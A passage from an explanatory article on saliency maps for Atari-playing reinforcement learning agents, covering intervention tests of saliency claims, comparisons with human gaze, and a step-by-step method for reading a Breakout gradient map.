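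Mapping outputs separately has helped researchers find faults. Rosynski and colleagues had an agent that scored 3,000 to 3,500 points in Seaquest, about as well as a comparable network without faults, so the score alone would not have revealed its two programming errors. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream, which the group traced to a wrongly linked layer and a mistake in merging the streams. Such a diagnosis needs only the general look of a map, so it doesn't matter if a bright patch is a few pixels off.

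### Claims that researchers tested

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a board of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* were often as bright on the displayed score as on the player. To find out what the agent did with the score, the researchers changed the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every few steps.
- They replaced it with random numbers at similar intervals.
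- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They made it count down from 3,000.

The changes to the score display reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. So the agent depended on the display, as the maps suggested. But the display's brightness in the maps changed over time in nearly the same way as in an unaltered game. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.26 and 0.29 for gradient maps, in the three cases with a listed result, and between −0.10 and −0.02 for perturbation maps. A reader of the maps could have guessed that the score mattered, but not which change to it would reduce the reward most.

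The second Amidar test did not support the impression that enemies seemed brighter on the maps when they were near the player, which had suggested that the agent had learned to spot approaching danger. On maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness over 1,000 frames ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04. For gradient maps, their table lists a slope, a correlation and a p-value of exactly 0 for every moved enemy. These entries look more like missing data than a finding, because a real correlation of zero would have a p-value near 1.

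Beylier and colleagues had better luck with a prediction about Breakout, where the bricks' share of the relevance was about three times as large in DQN and QR-DQN agents as in A2C and PPO agents. They recoloured the bricks and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (reward with the change − normal reward) / normal reward

A value of −1 means that the agent scored nothing. DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1 during training, while A2C and PPO agents stayed near 0. As a control, the group recoloured the score display and the wall above it. This changed a similar number of pixels, and no agent performed measurably worse.

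They then looked for a cause in the replay memory, which A2C and PPO lack. Larger memories raised the bricks' share on the map from about 25% to 60%, and DQN agents with smaller memories coped better with recoloured bricks. The pattern was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents. The larger share went with a real weakness, but the recolouring doesn't show what the fragile agents used the bricks for. They may have tracked which bricks were left, or the unfamiliar shade may have disrupted filters that also respond to the ball.

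Beylier and colleagues used two-ball Pong games to test whether a map could predict an agent's choice. They put 20 agents from each version of the game through 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly played the ball with the larger share of the relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change the preference. The result is most informative for the version in which both balls earned rewards, because knowing the rewards does not settle which ball those agents will prefer. Their maps gave more relevance to the second ball, and they played it more often. In the version with a worthless second ball, anyone who knew the rewards could have predicted the main preference without a map. But those agents' maps still gave the worthless ball some relevance, and the agents sometimes went for it.

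The main figures in both experiments used relevance maps, but the plain gradient showed the same preferences. It therefore also seems useful for comparing agents, even where it can't reliably show which pixel matters. Behavioural tests like these are still rare. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, which covers more than 250 papers, notes that the field has few counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently.

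### Comparing a map with where people look

Human gaze is a reference that does not depend on any saliency method. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared PPO agents on six Atari games with a model that predicts where expert players look. They used perturbation maps instead of gradient maps because gradient maps may highlight regions with no relevant objects.

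The correlation between the agents' maps and the gaze maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after it. More than half of the final similarity was present before training, since even an untrained network responds to conspicuous shapes. During training, similarity to gaze rose and fell with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.81. But both increase as training goes on, so they would correlate even if neither depended on the other.

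Nikulin and colleagues scored their agents' attention maps by how bright they were at the points where people had looked, measured in standard deviations above the average. In Breakout, finished agents of two designs played about equally well, with mean scores of 601 and 624, but their gaze scores were 1.34 and 0.51, so matching human gaze was evidently not necessary for playing well.

Saliency away from the objects distorts these comparisons. Correlation penalises it directly. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is meant to penalise a map only for missing places where people look. People can keep track of things without looking at them, so an agent shouldn't lose marks for covering more of the screen. But the measure first scales each map so that it adds up to 1. If a share u of the saliency falls where nobody looks, every other value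 shrinks by the factor 1 − u, and the divergence grows by

−ln(1 − u)

With u = 0.6, roughly the least that gradient maps put on the background in custom Pong, the penalty is 0.92 even if the rest of the map matches the gaze perfectly. For comparison, the gaze model of Guo and colleagues had a divergence of 1.41 from real players' gaze. A gradient map could therefore make an agent look much less human than a relevance map of the same agent would.

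The comparison with human gaze by Nikulin and colleagues could hardly distinguish a saliency map that is bright on the Breakout ball from one that is bright beside it. They blurred the points of gaze with a standard deviation of 5 pixels before computing the divergence between gaze and saliency. A saliency map with the same blurred shape, shifted 3 pixels to one side, would have a divergence of only 3² / (2 · 5²) = 0.18, while their actual maps scored between 2.9 and 3.5 in Breakout. They also pooled the points of gaze from the eight screen images behind each frame stack, which further blurs the record of a moving ball.

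Guo and colleagues also used human gaze to diagnose the agents' mistakes. Just before the agents lost a life, their saliency maps were less like human gaze than at other times in Montezuma's Revenge, but more like it in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers interpreted the mistakes in Montezuma's Revenge as failures to notice the right objects, and those in Ms. Pac-Man as bad decisions about objects the agents had noticed. The Montezuma's Revenge diagnosis depends on the assumption that agents ignore objects that are dark in the map, so it needs the same test as the distant cars in Freeway.

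The reverse mistake is also possible. In Breakout, the maps of agents trained to give distant rewards almost full weight were bright on the number of lives left, where people rarely look. People may use that number as much as the agents do without looking at it often, because they can remember it.

### Reading one map in order

Suppose a Breakout agent has just moved left under a falling ball, and its gradient map is bright beside the ball. A careful reading starts with the map itself:

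1. **Fix the output.** Take the gradient of Q(left) − Q(right), and choose a frame in which the ball is low enough for the two values to differ. If this map is faint but the map of the average Q-value is bright, the brightness concerns the state of the game and not the move.
2. **Keep the four frames apart.** Draw one map for each frame in the stack. If the bright patch in each older frame lies on the ball's position in that frame, the apparent halo was partly a trail.
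3. **Keep the sign.** Opposite signs on the two sides of the ball suggest that the output follows the ball's position. A single sign all around it suggests that extra light anywhere nearby would push the output the same way.
4. **Correct for area.** Divide the share of the saliency on each object by the object's share of the frame.
5. **Compare the ball with the ring around it.** A ball of 1 by 2 pixels has a surrounding ring, two pixels wide, of 28 pixels. If the ball has 1% of the saliency and the ring 14%, both are about 35 times as bright per pixel as the whole frame, and there is no dark spot to explain. If the ring has 28%, it is twice as bright per pixel as the ball.

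All five steps still describe small changes. Learning what the agent uses requires changing the frame by a realistic amount and recording the Q-values again.

| Change | Result | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the ball from all four frames | Q(left) − Q(right) changes a lot | The choice depends on the ball, however dark it is on the map |
| Erase the ball from all four frames | The difference hardly changes | The ball matters little to this choice |
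| Move the ball to the bright patch | The difference changes as the sign of the gradient predicts | The patch may mark a place where the ball would matter |
| Move the ball to the bright patch | The difference stays the same or changes the other way | The patch does not mark such a place |
| Add a second ball at the bright patch | The difference changes, though moving the first ball had no effect | The network responds to extra light there and not to where the only ball is |
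| Recolour the ball from white to ever darker greys | The difference is level at first and then changes | The response to the ball is saturated at full brightness |

A test that shifts the ball has to shift it by the same amount in all four frames. If the ball travels one pixel per frame and only its latest position is shifted by three, the input shows a sudden jump of up to four pixels, and any effect could come from the false speed. An equally large change to an irrelevant part of the image is a useful control. If it changes the Q-values just as much, the network may be reacting to an unusual image and not to the ball.

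Recording the chosen action also matters, because Q-values can change while the action stays the same. If Q(left) falls from 5.0 to 4.0 and Q(right) from 4.9 to 3.9, the agent expects a lower return but still goes left. If changing an object lowers every Q-value, the object affects the agent's forecast, and if the actions change too, it also affects how the agent plays. Running whole games with and without the change then shows whether the agent needs the object to score.

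Even a careful edit to a frame can change more than intended. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* calls this a "fat-hand" intervention and gives the example of moving the player to a new position. Moving the Breakout ball also changes its distance from the paddle, so a new action may be the right response to the new situation. Moving the ball and paddle sideways together keeps that distance, so an agent that relies on it should choose the same action as before, provided neither ends up near a wall. Erasing the ball leaves a screen like the one Breakout shows after the player loses a ball and before they fire the next, so the agent may respond as if it were time to press fire.
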